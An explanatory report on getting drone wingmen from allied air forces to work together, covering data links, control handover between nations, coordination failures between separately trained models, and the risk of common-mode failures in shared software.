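Countries can combine these arrangements, and Japan takes part in several at once. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Partners | What they share | How far it has got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command | Interface, data link and a baseline for autonomy | Agreed, and part of the June 2026 contract requirements | Aviation Week |
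| United States and Australia | Interface | MQ-28 has fired a missile with software that Boeing calls aligned with the US standard | Trimble |
| United States and the Netherlands | Aircraft, plus development of autonomy on an open architecture | Two aircraft on order, with Dutch personnel to work at Nellis | U.S. Air Force; Aeronautics Magazine |
| Organisations in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan | Supplier and toolkit (Hivemind), without a joint programme | Small test aircraft in Japan, search and rescue in Singapore, an uncrewed boat in Taiwan | Majumdar; Shephard |
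| Australia, Britain and the United States | Trained models for detecting and tracking targets | Exchanged between national aircraft in an April 2023 trial | Australian Department of Defence; Janes |
| United States and Japan | Research on decision models and runtime assurance | Research since December 2023, with runtime assurance added in 2025 | U.S. Air Force; U.S. Air Force |
| Germany, France and Spain | Combat Cloud and wingmen under FCAS | Governments have pledged to continue both after shelving the fighter | Aeronautics Magazine |
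| Britain, Italy and Japan | A crewed fighter under GCAP | In development, with delivery planned for 2035 | Aeronautics Magazine |

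## Getting aircraft of different nations to act together

Countries can share any of these layers and still have aircraft that can't fight as one formation. The aircraft have to exchange messages that mean the same thing at both ends. If a pilot from one country is to direct another country's wingman, the two air forces also need a safe way to hand over control. The aircraft must also behave compatibly in a fight, when nobody has time to give detailed orders. Public evidence is decent on message exchange, limited on handover between countries, and almost nonexistent on how models from different developers behave together.

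### Messages that mean the same at both ends

Aircraft can exchange a common list of messages only if their radios can carry them. Many NATO aircraft have Link 16, an encrypted network on which aircraft take turns to broadcast their positions and targets. Stealth fighters also use links that are harder for an enemy to detect, but the F-22 and the F-35 have different ones, which don't connect directly. When an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 by tablet in October 2025, both aircraft carried software-defined radios, according to SlashGear. Engineers can add a new type of signal to such a radio by loading software, so allies could add a common link without replacing much hardware. They would still have to share encryption keys, which governments restrict.

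The receiving aircraft can also misread a message that arrives intact. GPS receivers calculate height above a smooth mathematical surface, which in some parts of the world lies about 100 metres from mean sea level. If a fighter sends a height above that surface and the wingman reads it as a height above sea level, the wingman will fly at the wrong height without any sign of a fault. An interface standard such as A-GRA can settle such details, but the meaning of an order is harder to specify. "Defend this area" may or may not allow a wingman to chase an intruder 30 kilometres past the boundary, and two suppliers can interpret it differently while both following the standard.

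NATO has had a standard for controlling drones, STANAG 4586, since the 2000s. It puts a translator between the control station and the drone, which converts common messages into the commands of that particular aircraft. It also defines five levels of control:

| Level | What the foreign control station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data through somebody else |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
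| 3 | Control the sensors as well |
| 4 | Control the flight, except launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

The scale lets an ally share the use of a drone's camera while keeping control of the drone. NATO members have since been working on a broader standard, STANAG 4817, for systems that control uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea.

The older standard suits an operator who sends a drone along a route and points its camera. A wingman plans its own route, so level 4 does not specify enough about what a foreign pilot may tell it to do. Partners would probably want more specific permissions. For example, a foreign pilot might be allowed to send the wingman on patrol but not across a certain border, or to switch on its radar but not its jammer.

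### Handing over a wingman in flight

Suppose that an Australian crew in an E-7A, an airborne radar aircraft, is directing an MQ-28 and wants to pass it to an American pilot in an F-15EX. A safe handover would go roughly like this:

1. Before take-off, the Australians load the MQ-28 with a list of controllers it may accept, a cryptographic key for recognising each one, and the kinds of order each may give.
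2. In flight, the American pilot asks for the aircraft. The request names the functions wanted, say flight and sensors but not weapons.
3. The MQ-28 checks the digital signature on the request to establish who sent it. It then checks the list to establish whether that controller may have those functions.
4. The MQ-28 sends the F-15EX its position, fuel, weapons, current task, any limits in force, and what it will do if it loses the link. The pilot confirms that all of this has appeared on the display.
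5. The E-7A crew releases control. The MQ-28 changes controller in a single step, so that it never has two or none. It also raises a counter by one and from then on refuses any order that carries the old number.
6. The pilot sends a harmless first order, such as a small change of heading, and watches the MQ-28 carry it out. The E-7A crew keeps monitoring in case the American link fails.

The change of controller in step 5 is the delicate part. If the MQ-28 switches but its confirmation never reaches the E-7A, the E-7A's crew will think they still control it. Sending more confirmations doesn't fully solve this, because the last one can always get lost. The usual solution is for the MQ-28 to hold the only authoritative record of who controls it. Both crews then treat their own belief about who has control as provisional until the MQ-28 confirms it.

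The U.S. Air Force says that the human operator who decides on weapon release also "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which rules out even a short gap between controllers for American wingmen. Each handover must also specify whether the right to approve a shot passes with the aircraft. If that right stays with the E-7A crew, the American pilot could manoeuvre the MQ-28 into a firing position and then have to ask the crew for approval. Even if the software can transfer the right, the law may not allow a pilot to hold it over another nation's aircraft.

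The checks in step 3 also determine how much each country reveals. In July 2024 General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that allies could both share and protect their systems, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sees Secure Cooperation With International CCA Programs*. He pointed to multi-level security, in which one system holds data of several classifications and releases only what each user may see, and to zero trust, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside its own network. Allvin thought this was easier with software than with hardware. He may be right about the engineering, but Aviation Week noted that it was unclear how the American services' common standards would extend to close allies. Someone also has to decide what each ally may see, which took years for crewed aircraft.

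### A display that works for a foreign wingman

Step 4 works only if the pilot's display can show a foreign aircraft properly. In the February 2026 test, the F-22 pilot sent the MQ-20 on patrols and adjusted its route through Bashi, an interface made by the American company Autonodyne. In the US Navy test that NAVAIR (2026) described, the interface and the mission autonomy also came from different companies, so a fighter doesn't need a separate display from each wingman's manufacturer.

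A generic display could still omit information specific to a foreign aircraft. If an American pilot orders an MQ-28 to pursue a target and it turns back, the cause might be low fuel, a fault or an Australian restriction. The pilot would respond differently to each, so the uncrewed aircraft should report why it has not carried out an order.

Allies may also have to wait for the CCA interface that matters most to them, which is the one for the F-35. According to SlashGear, the F-22 should be the first American fighter to operate with CCAs, with the F-35 probably next. Many allies fly the F-35, but none flies the F-22.

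### The MQ-28 and Valiant Shield

Boeing makes the most ambitious public claim about handing control of an aircraft from one country to another. Glenn Ferguson, the company's MQ-28 director, told Trimble that American and Australian fighter pilots will be technically able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28. "Your CCA is my CCA", he said, adding that a British aircraft could take control of one in the same way. The American and Australian air forces have worked towards this since 2021.

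The MQ-28 then took part in Valiant Shield, a large US-led exercise in the Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July 2026. DVIDS's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026) announced before the exercise that the MQ-28 would fly with crewed fighters and that CCAs would carry out defensive and offensive missions against aircraft. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* later reported that it had flown alongside aircraft including F-35s, an F-15EX and several radar and electronic warfare aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, reports that the exercise also included a trial of refuelling and rearming at a forward site.

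The MQ-28 flew alongside an F-15EX during the exercise, but Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*, found it unclear whether that or any other aircraft had commanded it. Boeing and the Australian air force had previously shown that the MQ-28 could be controlled from an E-7A. This answers part of the technical question, but the demonstration didn't involve handing control to another country.

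General Kevin Schneider, who commands the US Air Force in the Pacific, said in July that most of the interaction at Valiant Shield had been within the test community. He said the two air forces could later examine command and control architectures and authorities with ordinary operators. He would probably have described that work as further along if American pilots had already been directing the MQ-28 routinely. Boeing's claim may well describe the interface accurately, but one publicly documented handover from an Australian controller to an American one would make it much more convincing.

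There is a precedent for granting permission. Schneider described American F-35 pilots from an operational unit flying Australian F-35s under an agreement signed by Australia's air force chief. Those pilots already knew the aircraft and its displays, so the arrangement required little technical work. An American pilot borrowing an MQ-28 would need permission, compatible equipment and some idea of how the aircraft is likely to behave.

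### Several wingmen with one company's software

On 9 November 2026, Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had flown several Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) together for the US Air Force. The flight took place on 26 October, a date Comoglio (2026) also gives in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. The aircraft flew in formation and carried out tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Stassis (2026) reports this as a first for CCAs in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

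In the October test, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Directing several aircraft is progress because they have to keep clear of each other and divide the work as well as follow orders. According to Shield AI (2026), its June production contract also focuses on this kind of coordination under human supervision.

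Shield AI's announcement did not say how many aircraft flew in the formation or, as UA.News notes, which models they were, so the formation may have been two aircraft of the same type. Defense Daily reports that the F-22 flight and the formation flight were separate tests. Neither is evidence that one pilot can direct a whole formation in combat.

For allies, the main limitation is that Hivemind was working only with other copies of Hivemind. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight with the same limitation, in which the software coordinated Shield AI's V-BAT with several Hornet drones from Destinus. The V-BAT usefully served as a flying radio relay, but both types of aircraft ran the same software. A test of whether different models can work together would put Hivemind on one aircraft and Anduril's Lattice or a European model on another, with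 no chance for the developers to tune them to each other.

Shield AI also expects that the US Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Such frequent updates would help a national fleet improve, but an ally that had checked that its wingmen worked well with the American ones might find the American ones behaving differently the next day.

### Why models trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers

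Self-play, the training method behind Helsing's Centaur, works well for duels because a duel has a winner and a loser. If a model finds an equilibrium in such a two-player game through self-play, its strategy holds up against any opponent. Cooperation, by contrast, often has many equally good solutions, and partners succeed only if they pick the same one. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does it.

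Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, without talking, and earn a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, the players can only guess, which earns 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9, guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11, while two players who both choose the odd lever earn 0.9 every time. But a model trained in self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, learns to avoid the odd lever, because the two can settle on any of the full-value levers and earn 1.0. Separately trained models settled on different levers, so they failed to coordinate when Hu and colleagues paired them.

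Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without having practised together. In the related field of ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins an unfamiliar team, such as a robot joining others at football, and can usually learn about its teammates as it goes. A wingman that joins an allied formation in mid-battle would face a bit of both, because it might observe its partners for a minute but could hardly retrain.

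Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' remedy, changes what training rewards. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when one player follows policy π₁ and the other π₂. Self-play looks for the pair that makes J(π₁, π₂) as high as possible. Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling of the situation that makes no difference to the score. For two wingmen, φ might swap left and right. A habit like "I always go left" would then clash with the relabelled partner half the time, and training would discourage it.

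Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Self-play models tend to invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. A partner from another training run takes the hint to be about blue cards and may play something else. Other-Play models scored better than self-play models when paired with separately trained partners, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people.

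Later experiments showed that Other-Play leaves much of the problem unsolved. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compared it with a method that trains a model to interpret its partner's moves as if they carried no private code. In the table, "self-play" is the score with copies of the same model, "cross-play" is the score with models from separate runs of the same method, and the last column is the score with bots trained to imitate human players.

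| Method, three-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-belief learning scored about 3.5 points lower than Other-Play with familiar partners and about 3 points higher with unfamiliar ones. An air force that judged the two methods only on how well its own aircraft worked together would choose Other-Play, the worse choice for a coalition. Both methods did much worse with the models that imitated human players, which hadn't learned to play by either method.

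Coordination is probably easier for aircraft than for Hanabi players in some respects. Wingmen can see where a partner is heading, and "take the nearest target" is an obvious choice that many models would find. But aircraft can face enemy jamming, and they have less time to recover from a misunderstanding.

### Two aircraft and two targets

Such a misunderstanding can arise when an Australian wingman, number one, and an American wingman, number two, must attack two targets. Suppose each training lineage (a model and its later releases) follows one of two conventions, each equally likely. Under "north first", number one takes the northern target and number two the southern one. Under "south first", they do the reverse.

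Two aircraft of the same lineage always split the targets correctly. With independent lineages, there are four equally likely combinations:

| Australian model | American model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North first | North first | Targets split |
| South first | South first | Targets split |
| North first | South first | Both attack the northern target |
| South first | North first | Both attack the southern target |

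The two aircraft therefore pick the same target half the time, as often as if each had chosen at random. If each aircraft has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the target it attacks, the pair destroys 1.4 targets on average by attacking separate ones, but only 0.91 by attacking the same one, which also leaves the other enemy aircraft free to shoot back.

The probability of one half applies to pairs of models, not to individual flights. Once the two countries have trained their models, the pair either clashes every time or never does, so one joint simulation of this situation would show which. Real tactics involve many such choices, though. If two models have to agree on ten independent conventions, each with a one-in-two chance, only about one pair in a thousand will agree on all ten. Agreement also becomes less likely with more countries. Five independent lineages would all share even a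 single convention only one time in 16.

#### Announcing the choice

The simplest fix is for number one to announce which target it will attack and stick to it, so that number two can take the other. This works with any pair of models, as long as both can interpret the message and it is settled which aircraft announces first. If jamming blocks the message, number two falls back on its own convention, and both aircraft choose the same target half the time. With one message in five lost, they would attack the same target in 10 per cent of cases.

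#### A common playbook

The partners could instead write down a rule before the flight that the lower-numbered aircraft takes the northern target. Both aircraft can then apply the rule without exchanging messages, but they need to see the same situation. If one aircraft's sensors place the targets in a different order from the other's, both aircraft will choose the same target. If the sensors disagreed in this way in 5 per cent of cases, the aircraft would clash in those cases. Jamming could make such clashes more frequent, even though the rule needs no message, because the aircraft could no longer compare what they see.

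Two copies of the same model also need matching pictures of the situation to act together. For this one decision, one written rule coordinates the aircraft as well as a shared model does, without the risk that identical models all make the same mistake. The shared model is more useful in the thousands of situations that nobody thought to put in the playbook.

#### Training with varied partners

A model could also learn to observe its partner and adjust. Suppose both aircraft detect that they are heading for the same target, and each then switches with a probability of one half. Half the time, exactly one switches and the clash is resolved. After three such rounds, the chance that they are still on the same target has fallen from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. If both always switched, they would go back and forth like two people trying to pass in a corridor, so the training has to produce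 some difference between them.

The wingman can make this repair without a radio message if it can see its partner with its own sensors. Jamming those sensors removes the repair's advantage, as does jamming the link if the wingman relies on position reports instead. The repair also takes time, because a turn may not be obvious for several seconds, and by then the aircraft may have passed the best moment to shoot.

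The chance of attacking the same target compares as follows:

| Arrangement | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models without a repair | 50% | 50% |
| Allocation message | 0% | 50% |
| Common playbook or the same model | 0% if the aircraft see the same situation | The share of cases in which they see it differently |
| Training with varied partners | Falls as the aircraft watch each other | The same if they can still see each other, otherwise up to 50% |

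A sensible coalition would combine these methods. Its aircraft would announce their choices, follow the playbook if they heard nothing, and keep watching each other in case of error. With the figures above, both the message and the playbook would fail in about 1 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.05), although the true figure would be higher if the same jamming also spoiled the shared picture. Trevithick quotes Schneider making a similar point about long-range attacks. Schneider expected weaknesses in any data path and wanted forces that could act on what they sensed themselves.

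### Can training alone produce good partners?

Researchers are still looking for a training method that would make the message and the playbook less necessary. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes methods that discourage arbitrary conventions, such as Other-Play, from methods that train a model with a diverse population of partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, say that training with diverse partners often fails to make a model reliable with unseen ones. They block some of the states a game can reach, which creates many variants of the game and exposes the model to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report better results on several benchmarks, including with human partners.

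Discouraging conventions can leave agents with no way to coordinate. If two identical wingmen face two identical targets, Other-Play removes the habit of going north but does not replace it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents read what their partner is attending to and converge on a shared choice. A wingman might similarly observe which target its partner has turned towards, but an enemy could observe this too and might learn to fake the cue.

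The most useful result for allies comes from *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies had mostly paired models from repeated runs of the same code, which is an easier test than allies would face, because two countries would each write their own code. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 models using 22 versions of the Other-Play training method, with different network designs and training settings. They discarded 11 versions that performed badly even when paired with themselves. In the remaining 11, models scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

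If that held for air combat, allies could agree on a training method, train separate models at home and still fly together. This compromise would be attractive because each country could keep its parameters secret. But the experiment was far removed from air combat. One team wrote all the versions and trained them on the same game, whereas allies would have simulators with different assumptions about missiles and radars. The versions that survived scored at least 5 when paired with themselves, so the models still did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one coordination method, which everybody had agreed on in advance. An air force that bought a finished model might not know how the supplier had trained it.

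Human pilots are an additional difficulty. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether scores with artificial partners predict success with people. It describes a planned study to test this, in which 100 participants will play alone and with four types of agent. Until there are more studies like this, a high cross-play score justifies testing a model in a simulator with allied pilots but does not replace that test.

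### Keeping clear of crewed aircraft

Drone wingmen must also avoid hitting the crewed aircraft they fly with. In 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon, who directs the US Marine Corps' aviation planning group, said that the service still had a lot to learn about flying a drone beside an F-35 with the two "not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* reports the remark and adds that the X-62A and a crewed F-16 exchanged data throughout their fights, so the X-62A always had the F-16's position without having to find it. An allied fighter with an incompatible link, or any fighter under jamming, might not provide its position.

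Aircraft flying near each other have little time to correct an error. If a wingman 150 metres to the side banks hard towards a fighter and pulls five g, it covers the gap in about two and a half seconds. If the wingman's last position report is half a second old, a fifth of that time has already passed. Existing sense-and-avoid systems offer limited help because, as TWZ notes, developers designed them mostly for controlled airspace, where aircraft fly much more predictably than in a fight.

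Avoiding a collision is a coordination problem like splitting two targets. If two aircraft meet head-on and each chooses a side independently, they can turn into each other's path. Airliners use a system that coordinates by radio which aircraft climbs and which descends. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, one crew followed that system and descended, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Coalition aircraft with separate national avoidance rules could conflict in the same way, even if each rule worked perfectly within its own fleet.

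The 2026 flights suggest that engineers have made progress since Brannon spoke, although these were planned tests with crews who knew what to expect. Pilots will need more than such tests to trust the drones. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports the Navy's view that its pilots must build confidence by flying with them. An allied pilot would have to do so with each foreign model, and perhaps again after a major update.

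In the meantime, allies can give each country's wingmen a separate altitude band. This is crude and takes away some of the freedom to climb and dive that makes a fighter useful. But it still works when jamming cuts every link, provided all the aircraft measure altitude from the same reference.

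## Estimating the chance that all aircraft fail together

Every aircraft in a formation depends on the common altitude reference, so an error in it affects all of them at once. A shared decision model creates a much larger dependence of the same kind. A planner cannot judge the added risk from the model's average error rate, because two fleets with the same average can have very different chances of losing most of their aircraft at once.

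### Forty wingmen with the same error rate

Suppose 40 wingmen from several countries meet a situation that nobody trained them for, such as a new kind of decoy, and each has a 0.02 probability of making the wrong choice. On average, 0.8 of them will be wrong (40 × 0.02), whether or not the errors are connected.

If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* aircraft are wrong is

C(40, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

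where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* aircraft out of 40. Adding the terms from 20 to 40 gives the chance that at least half the fleet is wrong, which is about 10⁻²³. No air force needs to plan for that. Small failures are common, though, and at least one aircraft errs in about 55 per cent of such situations.

If all 40 aircraft use the same model and receive the same inputs, they are either all correct or all wrong. The chance that at least half fail is then 0.02, or one novel situation in 50. In the other 49, no aircraft fails, so a shared model can look reliable for a long time before anyone notices the problem.

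How much this matters depends on the mission. If the only effect of each error is the loss of one aircraft, the two fleets lose the same number over a long war. However, a force defending an air base may cope easily with one or two bad decisions but collapse if 20 aircraft chase the decoy together.

### The F-22s at the date line

The US Air Force had a mild failure of this kind in February 2007, when it sent the F-22 on its first overseas deployment. Twelve of the fighters had to turn back on their way from Hawaii to Japan, according to FlightGlobal. The Air Force confirmed a software problem in the navigation system. Asked about rumours that the international date line had caused it, the Air Force declined to give details, citing operational security.

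Press reports gave more detail. The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007) reported that the F-22s' navigation systems crashed simultaneously as the aircraft's longitude changed from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) added that communications also failed and that the pilots tried rebooting without success. A retired major general told CNN that the fuel systems had failed too and that engineers needed about 48 hours to correct a couple of lines of code, according to a transcript reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. The official account, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only navigation and says that ten aircraft reached Japan after the correction.

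If the press accounts are right, the case closely fits the identical-error calculation, because every aircraft had the same code and received the same input within a short time. Rebooting could not help if it restarted the same code at the same longitude, and a spare F-22 would have failed too. The fighters got home because tankers with different navigation equipment were flying with them. The problem might have become serious in bad weather or without the tankers, although the Air Force commander in Hawaii called it "a minor issue".

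The F-22 had already gone through extensive testing at Edwards and Nellis, two bases in the American desert. Thomas Christie, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that it was almost impossible to test such complex software thoroughly. The common software also made the repair quick, because one correction worked for every aircraft.

### When only some failures are shared

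In most fleets, the aircraft's errors fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Reliability engineers often describe where they fall with a single number, the beta factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) defines it as the probability that, if one channel of a system fails, the others have also failed from a common cause.

Suppose that beta is 0.1 for the 40 wingmen, so that one tenth of each aircraft's failure probability comes from causes that affect the whole fleet. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the remaining 0.018 or so belongs to each aircraft separately. Separate failures almost never take out 20 aircraft at once, so the chance of losing at least half the fleet is practically equal to the shared part:

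| Errors | Average number of failures | Chance that no aircraft fails | Chance that at least half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 45% | about 10⁻²³ |
| One tenth shared | 0.8 | 48% | 0.002 |
| Identical | 0.8 | 98% | 0.02 |

Making nine tenths of the failures independent therefore cuts the risk of mass failure only tenfold, from one in 50 novel situations to one in 500. Full independence would have cut it by 21 orders of magnitude. A planner can reduce the risk most by reducing shared failures, and can nearly ignore the independent ones.

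Littlewood cites values of beta between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, based on rather sparse data. For the 40 wingmen, these would give a chance of mass failure between 0.0014 and 0.008. He also describes a system that needs two of its three components to work and whose failure probability must not exceed 0.001. Each component could have a failure probability of up to 0.018 if the components failed independently, but it must be below 0.005 with a realistic allowance for common causes.

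Beta may also change as the aircraft improve. Suppose that further testing halves each wingman's error rate to 0.01 but finds only faults that affect single aircraft. The shared part stays at 0.002, so beta rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but the chance of mass failure does not change. Littlewood raises this possibility and says that there is little hard evidence either way.

Identical software doesn't always mean a beta of 1, because the copies may receive slightly different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and so survived 82 per cent of software failures. In another experiment, researchers took inputs on which faulty programs had failed, altered them slightly and ran the programs again. The chance of a repeat failure ranged from zero to 99 per cent, depending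 on the fault. Wingmen spread over 20 kilometres see a decoy from different angles, so some may classify it correctly when others don't. But small differences in viewpoint would hardly help against a tactic that the model has never learned to counter.

### Why separate teams don't produce independent failures

The obvious way to reduce the shared part is to have different teams build different models. However, even teams that never speak to each other will generally make related mistakes, for reasons Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

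They start from the difficulty of each situation. Imagine that a great many teams each build a model to the same specification, and let θ(*x*) be the share of those models that fail in situation *x*. An intruder flying high in clear weather might have a θ near zero, and one flying low among wind turbines a much higher one. The chance that two separately built models both fail follows in three steps:

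1. In a known situation *x*, the failure of one model tells us nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Combat presents situations at random, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(*x*)² over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Write this as E[θ²].
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

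P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the chance of two aircraft failing together would be only the square of the average failure probability. The variance adds to that chance because some situations are harder than others. It is zero only if every situation is equally hard, which hardly ever happens.

For example, suppose that 99 per cent of situations defeat a model with probability 0.01 and the other 1 per cent always do:

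| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 | 1.99% |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.0199² | 0.04% |
| Both fail, in fact | 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 1² | 1.01% |

Two models built by teams working in complete isolation fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third or even a tenth model would hardly reduce the chance of a joint failure, because all the models fail in the hard 1 per cent of situations.

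A pilot can also use the result during a fight. Before anything goes wrong, each wingman has about a 2 per cent chance of failing. Once one has failed, the situation is probably hard, and a second wingman with a separately built model has a 51 per cent chance of failing too (0.0101 ÷ 0.0199). After one strange decision, the pilot should trust the other wingmen much less, even those from another country and company.

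Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run side by side and vote on the output. They assumed a plausible spread of difficulty, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, and asked how many versions the system would need to get its failure probability below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but their model gave 17. They also found cases in which adding versions makes the system more likely to fail. If 60 per cent of versions fail in some situation, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong output. The numbers depend on assumed spreads of difficulty, because nobody had measured one. The formula doesn't depend on those assumptions, but it does require the versions to come from the same pool of possible programs.

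The weighting in step 2 is also a problem for air combat, because an enemy who discovers a hard situation will create it on purpose. A situation that makes up 1 per cent of a test set could therefore be far more common in war.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A year later, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provided evidence from real programmers. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program. It read simulated radar reflections, tested them against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

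Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They required each program to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

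In Knight and Leveson's counts, when one program failed on a case, a given other program also failed on it about 1.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.07 per cent on a case chosen at random. The failures were far from independent, which was the study's main finding, but they were also far from identical, so diversity can still be useful to allies. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if the 27 programs are grouped in threes and each trio votes, the trios are on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some trios still did worse than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that any particular set will be more reliable.

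Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Programs from the two universities also had failures in common, so geographical distance alone had not led the students to make different mistakes.

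Most of the students in the experiment had little professional experience, and their programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Still, Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments also found more joint failures than would be expected if versions failed independently. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the first one's failures, which is useful but far less than would be expected if the failures were independent.

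### Making models differ on purpose

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that every team draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both models fail is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

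The covariance measures whether the same situations are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose half of all engagements take place over cluttered ground and half under jamming. A model built by method A fails 3 per cent of the time over clutter and 1 per cent under jamming, and a model built by method B does the reverse. Each fails 2 per cent of the time overall. Two models built by method A fail together in 0.05 per cent of engagements, and one model of each type in 0.03 per cent. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 0.04 per cent for either pair.

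The advantage is real but easily lost. If both methods always fail in another 1 per cent of situations, the joint failure rate rises back above 1 per cent, and the difference between 0.05 and 0.03 would be too small to notice. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They do think it reasonable to expect two different but equally good methods to do somewhat better than one method used twice.

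That last condition matters because an unusual method may simply be worse. A hand-written behaviour tree probably has different blind spots from a neural network, but if it loses most of its fights, pairing it with the network may give a higher joint failure rate than pairing two networks. The tree also needs to succeed where the network fails, which has to be tested rather than inferred from how differently the two work.

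Littlewood and Miller also asked how to spread a limited number of methods over several versions. If only one of five versions needs to succeed and three equally good methods are available, the best arrangement uses all three as evenly as possible (AABBC rather than AAABC). This might suit a search in which only one wingman needs to recognise the target. The rule does not always hold for majority voting, since Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which a two-out-of-three vote among different methods does worse than a vote among versions from a single method.

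For allied air forces, the most useful difference between models is probably in how they learn about the enemy, because teams that share a simulator also share its mistakes. Giving each team its own simulator, with estimates from a different intelligence staff, directly addresses this common cause of failure. It also costs more, and the two resulting models may recommend different tactics.

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether software diversity is worth the trouble. Airbus used separately developed flight control software on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which are an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Allies face the same difficulty, since five national teams working in isolation can't warn each other that the common specification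 is wrong.

### What language models show

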